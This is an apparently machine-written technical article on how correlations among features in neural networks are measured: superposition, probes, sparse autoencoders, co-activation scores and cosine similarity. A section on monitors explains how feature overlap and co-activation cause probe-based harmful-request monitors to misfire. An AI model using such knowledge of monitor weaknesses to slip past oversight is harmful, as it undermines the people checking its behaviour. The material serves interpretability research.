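# Correlations among features in neural network representations and how they are measured

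## Units, directions and features, and three ways they can be related

Correlations among features in a neural network are relations between the properties of an input that the network represents internally. A network turns each sentence or image it processes into lists of numbers, one list per layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, read properties of the input from those numbers, such as whether a text is in French, whether a picture contains a dog, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. These properties can be related in three ways. Two properties can tend to occur in the same inputs, as French text and mentions of Paris do. The numerical patterns that represent them can be similar. Changing one property inside the network can also change the output with respect to the other. "Correlated features" can mean any of these, and a measurement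 of one is weak evidence about the others.

### Activations as sums of feature directions

A layer consists of units, often called neurons. For each input, a unit outputs one number, its activation, and the activations of a layer with m units form a vector h with m coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It has a value on each input, such as 1 or 0 for "is written in French", or a graded value for how positive a review sounds. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively favoured one. Much later work takes its vocabulary from this report, which was led by the AI company Anthropic.

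Most work on the subject assumes that the activation vector is a weighted sum with one term per feature:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f lists the values of d features on the input, and the columns w₁, …, w_d of the matrix W are the feature directions. Increasing feature i by one while holding the other features fixed moves the activation vector by wᵢ. In an old example from word embeddings, the vectors language models use to encode single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The activations are a linear function of the features in this model, but the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input.

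This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is an approximation. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a residual term ξ to the sum for whatever the listed features leave out. They also review cases that are hard to fit to the model. In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle in one plane and the months of the year lie on a circle in another. Researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features that the network has compressed.

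The equation does not single out the units' own axes. If we multiply a word embedding by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, we get the same network in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The nonlinearity makes the units' axes special and encourages features to align with them, though often they do not.

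### Superposition and polysemantic units

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A layer that represents more features than it has units must therefore let some feature directions overlap, where overlap means the inner product (or the cosine) of two directions. Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions in such a way that each can still be read back. The formal definition in current use comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and Shi and colleagues adopt it. It sets two conditions on a set of features. Every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder, meaning any function that maps h to estimates f̂ of the feature values, recovers each feature to within a tolerance ε:

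R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ) ≥ 1 − ε

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the feature's average every time. Definitions of superposition vary. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) requires only that h be a linear function of more features than it has dimensions. This forces some overlap between features but does not guarantee that they can be recovered from h.

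In the smallest example, two features share one unit. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the two have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when p is 0.05. A purely linear decoder cannot use the sign in this way, and its R² stays at 0.5 however rare the features are.

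That price is interference: the contribution of other active features to the readout of one. If one reads feature i by taking the inner product of h with some vector vᵢ, the result is

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ i

and the sum is the interference. Early accounts treated it as noise for the network to suppress, although Prieto and colleagues found that it can also help when correlated features push each other's readouts in the right direction.

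A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such units, but so does a change of axes. If two features are stored along the axes of two units and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for a definition in terms of directions, since a rotation changes what every unit responds to but preserves all the inner products between directions. Polysemantic units also occur in networks with enough units for each feature to have its own, where random initialisation happened to place several features on the same unit.

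### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers don't know W or f for a trained network. They have to estimate both from its activations, and they mostly use two tools to do this.

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a labelled property from activations. To fit one, a researcher records the activation vector h for inputs with known labels, then finds a weight vector v and an offset b so that v·h + b is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. For text there is one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and the simplest probe averages v·h over the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive partly because they add little computation, since the model computes the activations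 anyway. A successful probe shows that the property is readable from the layer, but not whether the network uses it. Even networks with random weights make many functions of the input linearly readable.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns h into a long list of coefficients z, and a decoder, which rebuilds h as a weighted sum:

z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h while few coefficients are active on any one input. Each element of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The list z is usually much longer than h, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one feature, though this may not happen. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even a latent with the right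 direction can fail as a detector, because the encoder may never activate it when the feature is present. The inner products between columns of D describe how the latents' directions overlap. The products between the encoder's vectors and those columns determine how much one latent's contribution affects the encoder's reading of another. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) stresses that these two sets of products need not be similar.

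Both tools are used to observe activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record what the network then outputs. They can add a multiple of a direction to h (steering), remove the component of h along a direction (ablation), or set an SAE latent to a chosen value and decode the result back into the network. Observation and intervention can lead to different conclusions about the same unit. Shi and colleagues, describing 2023 work by Gurnee and others, report that single units in the Pythia language models detect French text. Ablating one such unit raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

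### Co-activation, overlap and dependence

"Correlated features" can refer to three different relations. Co-activation is how often two features are active on the same input, which depends only on the data. Overlap depends only on the geometry of the representation. Dependence under intervention means that changing one feature's value inside the network changes what the network then does with respect to the other. Toy networks with two units are enough to distinguish the three.

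Suppose "is in French" has direction (1, 0) and "mentions Paris" has direction (0, 1), the two nearly always occur together in the training text, and later layers read the units separately. Co-activation is then high and overlap is zero, and adding to the first unit doesn't change how the network handles Paris.

Suppose two statistically independent features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap is 0.6. The next layer reads the first feature as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and the second as 1.25h₂. Moving h along (1, 0) changes only the first reading. Moving it along (0.6, 0.8) changes the first by 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 and the second by 1. The directions overlap, but the features occur together no more often than by chance, and they don't interfere with each other downstream because the next layer's weights correct for the overlap.

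Dependence can also occur without the other two relations. For example, if two independent features have perpendicular directions and the next layer computes max(0, h₂ − h₁), the first feature suppresses the second. If the two never occurred on the same input, recorded activations would not reveal this suppression. Detecting it would require switching one feature on while the other was present.

Recent work draws the same distinctions in trained networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes two kinds of independence. Two directions are independent at the level of the data when they track causally unrelated properties, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb. They are independent at the level of the subspace when moving along one does not change the decision that the other controls. A model can process related properties independently, and it can offset the influence of one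 direction on another in normal operation. For SAE latents, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that a high cosine between two latents' directions shows that they write to similar places in activation space, but not whether they fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. Latents with a low cosine can still be related, because two latents that each have a low cosine with a later one can jointly activate it.

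*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their firing patterns can vary independently, even when the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. Its causal measure compares how the output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, with the same derivatives on every input, this score equals the co-activation of the two latents times the cosine of their directions after the network has transformed them, so it cannot exceed their co-activation. The bound does not apply to the suppression example because adding a feature can create combinations that never occur in the data, whereas removing one tests only inputs on which it occurs.

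Features can be dependent in more than one way. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain to study SAEs they trained on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents were predictive of only one of the four concepts. The researchers then took the latent that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the final layer to measure which concepts changed. Many of them did. For one common SAE design on Pythia-70M, with concepts nearly uncorrelated in the training data, the average effect on the intended concept was only 0.29 times the summed effect on the others. Yet steering two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so a test for interaction alone would have classed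 the latents as independent even though each affected several concepts. The sentences came from a simple grammar and covered only four concepts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary text, but the experiment shows that a latent predictive of only one concept can still affect others when steered.

### What a correlation between units contains

The quantity easiest to compute in a real network is the correlation between two units over many inputs. The additive model shows what goes into it. Subtract averages from both sides of h = Wf to get h − E[h] = W(f − E[f]). The covariance matrix of h, the table of how each pair of units varies together, is the expected product of this vector with its own transpose, and since W is the same for every input it comes outside the expectation:

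Cov(h) = E[W(f − E[f])(f − E[f])ᵀWᵀ] = W Cov(f) Wᵀ

Written out for two units a and b, with W_ai for the a-th coordinate of wᵢ, this reads

Cov(h_a, h_b) = Σᵢ W_ai W_bi Var(fᵢ) + Σ_{i≠j} W_ai W_bj Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ)

When the features are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero but the first remains, because any feature that contributes to both units makes them vary together. An unmodelled residual that is independent of the features adds its own covariance.

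With the two directions from before, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and two independent features f₁ and f₂ of variance 1, the units are h₁ = f₁ + 0.6f₂ and h₂ = 0.8f₂. The units have variances of 1.36 and 0.64, a covariance of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a correlation of 0.48/√(1.36 × 0.64), or about 0.51.

Reading along the feature directions gives values that are more correlated than the units. The readouts are w₁·h = f₁ + 0.6f₂ and w₂·h = 0.6f₁ + f₂. Each has variance 1.36 and their covariance is 1.2, so they correlate at about 0.88, which is also higher than the directions' overlap of 0.6. In general, two independent features of equal variance whose unit-length directions have overlap c give readouts that correlate at 2c/(1 + c²), because each readout contains a share of the other's feature. An overlap of 0.1 gives a correlation of about 0.2.

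Correlations between features affect the results in ways that are hard to predict. The table keeps the same two directions and varies only the true correlation between the features.

| Correlation of the features | Correlation of the units | Correlation of the readouts along w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| −0.88 | −0.51 | 0 |

Units can thus be uncorrelated even when the features they represent strongly exclude each other, and the readouts of such features can even correlate positively. With two features in two dimensions, anyone who knows W can recover f₁ and f₂ exactly, using the corrected readouts h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂, and then compute their true correlation. When there are more features than units, W has no such inverse, and no linear readout separates all the features on every input.

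Feature directions can overlap without making the units correlate. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) analyzes N uncorrelated features with random unit-length directions in K dimensions, where N is far larger than K. The expected covariance matrix of the units is N/K times the average feature variance times the identity matrix, so on average the units do not correlate even though the feature directions overlap. Conversely, perpendicular directions can yield correlated units. If two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the unit axes and have variances of 1 and 4, the units correlate at 0.6 in absolute value, even with no overlap and no co-activation. Many different pairs of W and Cov(f) produce the same unit covariance matrix.

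### Monitors and edits that reach the wrong feature

Overlap and co-activation can both cause errors in tools that target a single feature. If a monitor reads along w₁ in the example above and raises an alarm when the reading exceeds 1, an input with a first feature of 0 and a second feature of 2 produces a reading of 1.2 and a false alarm. This error comes from overlap. Co-activation can cause a similar error because a probe trained on data in which two properties occur together may learn to track either one. This makes cybersecurity a difficult case, since Kramár and colleagues observe that harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with defence. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of the prompts in an independent set of benign prompts that sounded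 harmful. Those rates alone are not enough to distinguish errors caused by overlap from errors caused by co-activation.

Editing one feature can also affect another. Ablating w₁ in the example turns h into (0, 0.8f₂). A later layer that reads along w₂ then receives 0.64f₂, so an edit aimed at the first feature has removed 36% of the second feature's signal. A later layer that reads 1.25h₂ still receives f₂ in full. Whether the edit is harmful therefore depends on the later layer's weights, which cannot be determined from the activations or the feature directions.

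Such side effects are common in practice. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three open language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and measured behaviours other than the one they were steering. Steering against hallucination, the invention of facts, shifted political answers by between 25% to the right and 28% to the left, depending on the model. Suppressing refusals lowered performance on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) attributes such spillover to superposition and to steering directions that are not perpendicular. Siu and colleagues do not claim a cause, and their measurements could not support such a claim, because both overlapping directions and perpendicular directions that later layers combine would produce this drift.

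## Measuring the relation between two features

To trace a side effect to its cause, researchers first score how closely two features are related. Correlations and counts measure how the features activate together, cosine similarity measures how much their directions overlap, and a measure from 2026 combines both. None of these scores measures how changing one feature affects the other, because computing them doesn't change anything inside the network.

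### Correlation between graded activations

Suppose a researcher records two quantities x and y on N inputs, such as the activations of two units or of two SAE latents. Their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xₙ − x̄)(yₙ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xₙ − x̄)² × Σ(yₙ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and the sums run over the inputs. It is 1 if all the points (xₙ, yₙ) lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Multiplying x or y by a positive number does not change it, which is convenient because units and latents differ widely in scale. A correlation of zero does not imply independence. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², then r is 0 even though x determines y.

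A few extreme inputs can dominate r. If two unrelated units each have variance 1 over 10,000 inputs, changing both their outputs to 100 on one input raises their correlation from 0 to about 0.5.

SAE latents have a different problem, because they are zero on most tokens. Suppose two latents fire on the same 100 tokens out of 10,000. On half of these, the first has strength 1 and the second 3, and on the other half the strengths are reversed. The correlation is −1 among the tokens where they fire, but +0.60 over all 10,000 tokens, because both latents are zero on the other 9,900. A single r therefore mixes whether the latents fire on the same tokens with whether their strengths rise and fall together when they do.

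### Co-activation as on or off

Many researchers ignore activation strength and record only whether each latent fires. Four counts then describe a pair of latents A and B: the number of tokens on which both fire (n₁₁), only A fires (n₁₀), only B fires (n₀₁), and neither fires (n₀₀). We write n_A and n_B for the number of tokens on which each latent fires, and N for the total number of tokens.

The table compares six scores. In the first three cases, A and B each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens. They fire together on 50 tokens in the first case, 1 in the second (the number expected if they are independent), and none in the third. In the last case, B fires on 1,000 tokens, including all 100 on which A fires.

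| Score | Formula | Together on 50 | Together on 1 | Never together | A fires only with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n_A(N − n_A) n_B(N − n_B)) | 0.49 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard similarity | n₁₁ / (n_A + n_B − n₁₁) | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Dice coefficient | 2n₁₁ / (n_A + n_B) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Overlap coefficient | n₁₁ / min(n_A, n_B) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
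| Simple matching | (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / N | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Pointwise mutual information (bits) | log₂( N n₁₁ / (n_A n_B) ) | 5.6 | 0 | −∞ | 3.3 |

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two lists of zeros and ones. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The Dice coefficient is the number of joint firings divided by the average of n_A and n_B. It equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the two always rank pairs in the same order. The overlap coefficient is the share of the rarer latent's firings that coincide with the other's, and is unrelated to overlap between directions. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the latents agree, including tokens on which both are silent. Pointwise mutual information, which linguists use to find words that occur together, compares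 the number of joint firings with the number expected under independence.

Simple matching is nearly useless for rare latents, because most of the score comes from tokens on which neither latent fires. It gives 0.98 to a pair that never fires together and only 0.91 to a pair in which one latent never fires without the other. Phi can reach 1 only if both latents fire equally often, so it gives the second pair just 0.30. The overlap coefficient gives that pair 1, but it would also give 1 to a latent that fired on a single token, if the other also fired there. Pointwise mutual information is biased even more strongly towards rare latents. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, two latents that each fire once, on the same token, score 13.3 bits, while two that fire on the same 100 tokens score 6.6.

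None of these scores is a good measure of whether two rare features exclude each other. If both fire on a fraction p of tokens, the lowest possible phi is −p/(1 − p), which is −1 for p = 0.5 but only −0.01 for p = 0.01. Pointwise mutual information falls to minus infinity when the features never fire together, which can exaggerate the evidence for exclusion. In 10,000 tokens, two independent features with p = 0.01 would fire together once on average, and there is a 36% chance that they would not do so at all. In 100,000 tokens, they would fire together 10 times on average, and the chance of seeing no joint firings would be less than 1 in 20,000. If none occurred, phi would still be −0.01 despite the strong evidence for exclusion.

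*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these scores except pointwise mutual information on an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Grouping latents by phi gave the closest match to grouping them by direction. This supports using phi to look for a link between co-activation and geometry, but it does not show that phi is the most accurate measure of co-activation.

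### Thresholds, windows and millions of pairs

Before computing any of these scores, a researcher must decide what counts as firing. Li and colleagues required a coefficient above 1. Suppose that A and B both have positive coefficients on 50 tokens, that B's coefficient is below 1 on 40 of them, and that all other positive coefficients are above 1. If any positive value counts as firing, phi is 0.49. With a threshold of 1, B fires on only 60 tokens, 10 of them with A, and phi falls to 0.12.

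The window in which two latents count as occurring together matters at least as much. Li and colleagues counted two latents as occurring together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, because they were looking for latents that fire in the same kinds of document. Suppose one latent fires on opening brackets and another on closing brackets, 100 times each in 10,000 tokens. They never fire on the same token, but when the text is split into 40 blocks of 250 tokens, both fire in the same 10 blocks and in no others. Phi is −0.01 when computed across tokens and 1 when computed across blocks.

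Longer windows can also make unrelated latents look related. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens appears in 92% of 256-token blocks. Two such latents that fire independently have a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 across blocks. Their phi coefficient is 0 because phi subtracts the co-occurrence expected by chance.

An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so some unrelated pairs will appear related by chance. If every latent fired independently on 100 of 10,000 tokens, the expected number of joint firings per pair would be one, but about 430,000 pairs would fire together at least five times. About seven pairs would do so at least ten times, which corresponds to a phi of 0.09, and some 49 million would never fire together. Testing each pair at the conventional 5% significance level would flag millions of unrelated pairs, so a researcher has to correct for the number of tests.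 Dividing 5% by 134 million gives a threshold of about 4 in 10 billion for each pair. A phi of 0.49 would easily pass, but many weaker relations would not. Tokens from the same document are also not independent, which makes the effective sample smaller than the token count. A researcher can allow for this by shuffling a latent's firing patterns between whole documents and measuring how large the scores become by chance.

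High cosines also occur by chance. The cosine between two random directions in m dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√m. In 768 dimensions, the width of the small language model Pythia-160M, the typical difference is 0.036. Among 134 million pairs of random directions in that space, the largest cosine would be about 0.2.

Some SAEs are designed so that exactly k of p latents fire on every token. The average pair of latents then fires together on a fraction k(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)) of tokens, no matter which latents fire. For k = 40 and p = 16,384, that is about once every 172,000 tokens. For most pairs in an SAE of this size, a count of zero co-activations is therefore uninformative unless the sample has far more than 10,000 tokens.

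### Why cosine depends on the coordinates

The cosine similarity of two feature directions u and v is u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which equals their inner product if both have length 1. Computing it requires no firing threshold or window. But its value depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations, and often the network could use other coordinates and behave the same way.

As with word embeddings, multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A and undoing this in the next layer's weights gives the same network in different coordinates. But each feature direction w becomes Aw, so the inner product of two directions u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀAᵀAv. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve every angle. Some researchers call this choice of coordinates a gauge freedom, a term from physics.

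If the corrected readouts h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂ become the new coordinates, the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine falls from 0.6 to 0, and the next layer reads each coordinate directly. The two networks still give the same output for every input. With a suitable choice of A, any two non-parallel directions can have any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

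Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer in two small image classifiers and its inverse into the final layer, then measured how similarities between activation vectors changed. In a network for handwritten digits, the cosine between the activation vectors of two images changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of a typical image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of images. All predictions stayed the same. Because Cain chose the matrices, the experiment shows that similarities can change this much without affecting predictions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training runs differ by this much.

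Some quantities stay the same when the activations are transformed by an invertible matrix A. A feature direction w becomes Aw, and a probe's weight vector v must become (A⁻¹)ᵀv to give the same readings, so their inner product is unchanged. The interference terms vᵢ·wⱼ therefore do not depend on the coordinates, although the cosines between feature directions do. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work through many such cases in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. An SAE's coefficients, and hence all its co-activation scores, are also unchanged if its encoder and decoder are transformed to match the activations. A new SAE trained on the transformed activations could find different latents, because training minimises a squared distance, which A can change.

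How freely the basis can be changed without changing what the network computes depends on where in the network one measures. If a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, later weights generally cannot undo a change of basis A applied before it. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, do allow such changes. A head scores a pair of tokens by the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, so multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its transposed inverse leaves every score the same. Schemes that encode token positions by rotating these vectors reduce this freedom but do not remove it. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on the cosines between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. The same change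 has no effect on the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, so it is no reason to distrust cosines there. Many transformers also divide the residual vector by its length before a layer reads it, which rules out most changes of basis in the residual stream.

Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in one trained network's weights are facts about that network, but they argue that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion must first show that the same angles recur across training runs.

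### Choosing an inner product

One response is to choose the coordinates by a rule. Whitening multiplies the activations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ, after which all directions have the same variance and no two units correlate. The inner product of two feature directions after whitening equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where u and v are the directions in the original coordinates. This number does not depend on the original coordinates, because if an invertible matrix A changes the activations h to Ah, then u and v become Au and Av, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the factors of A cancel.

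It does depend on the data, and more heavily than it might seem. Suppose there are as many features as units and their directions, the columns of W, are linearly independent. Since Σ = W Cov(f) Wᵀ,

wᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ wⱼ = [Cov(f)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ

and W has disappeared. With two features, the cosine of their directions after whitening is simply minus their correlation. (With more, it is minus the partial correlation, which takes the other features into account.) The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become perpendicular if their features are uncorrelated, and so would any other two directions. Whitening thus makes cosine independent of the coordinates by turning it into a statement about co-activation. With more features than units, the cancellation is not exact.

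Whitening can also magnify noise. In Cain's digits network, the variances along the principal directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the direction with the lowest variance about 50 times as much as the one with the highest.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a way to choose an inner product for language models. The final layer of a language model turns the text so far into a vector λ and gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where γ(y) is a learned vector for that word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transposed inverse of A leaves all the probabilities the same. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it cannot determine which inner product to use.

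Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by its meaning. They represent a concept by the differences between pairs of words, such as "queen" minus "king" for male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English to French and English to Russian are not. Park and colleagues look for an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

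⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where the covariance is over all words in the vocabulary, each counted once. *When Language Representations Interact* describes the equivalent procedure of whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary inner products.

Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular does not fully determine the rule. In d dimensions, it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. Their method also covers only the final layer, while most probes and SAEs use earlier ones, and it works only for concepts that pairs of single words can express, which excludes concepts such as sycophancy.

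In the language model LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. The exceptions formed groups of related concepts, such as verb forms and pairs of languages. Park and colleagues also used the inner product to construct steering vectors. After the words "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely than "king" and did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". This second test is not fully independent of the first, because adding a vector s to λ at the final layer changes the log-odds between two words by exactly s·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). A gender steering vector built from the causal inner product therefore has a small side effect on capitalisation exactly when the inner product between gender and capitalisation is small.

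Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the near-perpendicularity is largely automatic. They took the code from a follow-up study, which applied the same inner product to concept hierarchies in the model Gemma-2B, and ran it on their own categories. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" also came out nearly perpendicular, and the pattern persisted when random vectors replaced the trained word vectors. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of this LLaMA-2 model, are already nearly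 perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

Given this critique, values near zero provide little evidence, though the inner product itself may still be valid. Values further from zero are more informative, but some of them also arise automatically. If all word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, "walks" minus "walk" and "walking" minus "walk" would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract "walk". Concepts whose word lists share words will therefore look related even with random vectors. The same concern applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which found 28 contrasts between pairs of languages to be largely separable in three multilingual models. Interpreting such a result requires the same scores for random groups of words.

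### Effective interference

Because cosine ignores how often latents fire together, Costa and Tolooshams combine overlap with co-activation in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. For SAE latents i and j with unit-length decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ and coefficients zᵢ and zⱼ, which are never negative, their effective interference is

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the overlap of the directions, π is the fraction of tokens on which both latents fire, and M is the average product of their coefficients on those tokens. The definition comes from expanding the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction ĥ = Σ dᵢzᵢ. The average squared length is the sum of E[zᵢ²] over all latents plus the sum of Iᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs of different latents. Effective interference is therefore the part of this average that comes from a pair rather than from either latent alone.

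Pairs with the same total can be very different:

| | Overlap ρ | Co-activation frequency π | Mean product M | Effective interference | Average of ρzᵢzⱼ when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, weak pair | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Rare, strong pair | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.002 | 20 |

The first pair interacts slightly on one token in 50, while the second interacts 200 times as strongly but on only one token in 10,000. The second pair is the greater concern for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a single reading is too high, which is a reason to report the three factors as well as their product.

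Effective interference does not measure association, because two independent latents with overlapping directions sometimes fire together by chance and so have a nonzero score. It also depends on the choice of coordinates. Doubling dᵢ and halving zᵢ leaves the score unchanged, but a general change of basis alters dᵢ·dⱼ and therefore the score.

Costa and Tolooshams used the measure to study how SAEs deal with overlapping directions. The problem is easiest to see in a tied SAE, which uses the same vector to detect a latent and to write it into the reconstruction. Let the directions be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) again, and let both features have value 1, so that h = (1.6, 0.8). Interference raises the reading along each direction from 1 to 1.6, so the reconstruction is (2.56, 1.28), which is 60% too long.

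The SAE can correct this error by making the directions perpendicular. It can also subtract a constant of 0.6 from each reading or multiply each by 0.625, but these corrections are exact only when the other feature has its usual strength. An untied SAE, whose encoder and decoder have separate vectors, can keep the directions as they are and use the readouts h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂, which both return 1.

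For the tied SAE without constants or multipliers, Costa and Tolooshams derive what one small training step does to the overlap of two latents that are the only ones firing on an input:

ρ_new ≈ ρ − 2ηρ ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

where η is the step size. The overlap moves towards zero whether it is positive or negative, but this effect occurs only on inputs where both latents fire. Training should therefore separate latents that often fire together and may leave others overlapping. The derivation covers only two active latents and very small steps.

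Costa and Tolooshams tested the prediction with more active latents by training SAEs on residual-stream activations after layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, about 40 of which were active per token, and training used 200 million tokens. They compared four common designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents, and varied how much freedom the encoder had in each. During training, the overlap across all pairs rose while effective interference fell from an early peak, so a researcher who looked only at cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

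When the encoder had more freedom, latents that often fired strongly together kept positive overlaps. In untied SAEs, positive and negative cross-terms together amounted to 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction, and 15–25% remained after they partly cancelled. Yet for pairs that often fired strongly together, the inner products between one latent's encoder vector and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero. Their decoder directions overlapped, but the latents hardly disturbed each other's detection, much like the corrected readouts in the toy example. In tied SAEs, large positive and negative terms mostly cancelled, so a small net total did not mean weak interactions between latents.

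The untied SAEs also reconstructed the activations better, leaving 8–9% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10–13% for the tied ones. Positive interference is not necessarily beneficial, however. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive, but they stress that the sign describes only how two contributions combine. The reconstruction error also depends on how well ĥ lines up with h. In the toy example, the cross-term is positive both in the tied SAE (0.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 1.54), which overshoots by 60%, and in the untied one (0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6), which is exact. The sign also does not show whether the latents are interpretable or how they affect the network's output.

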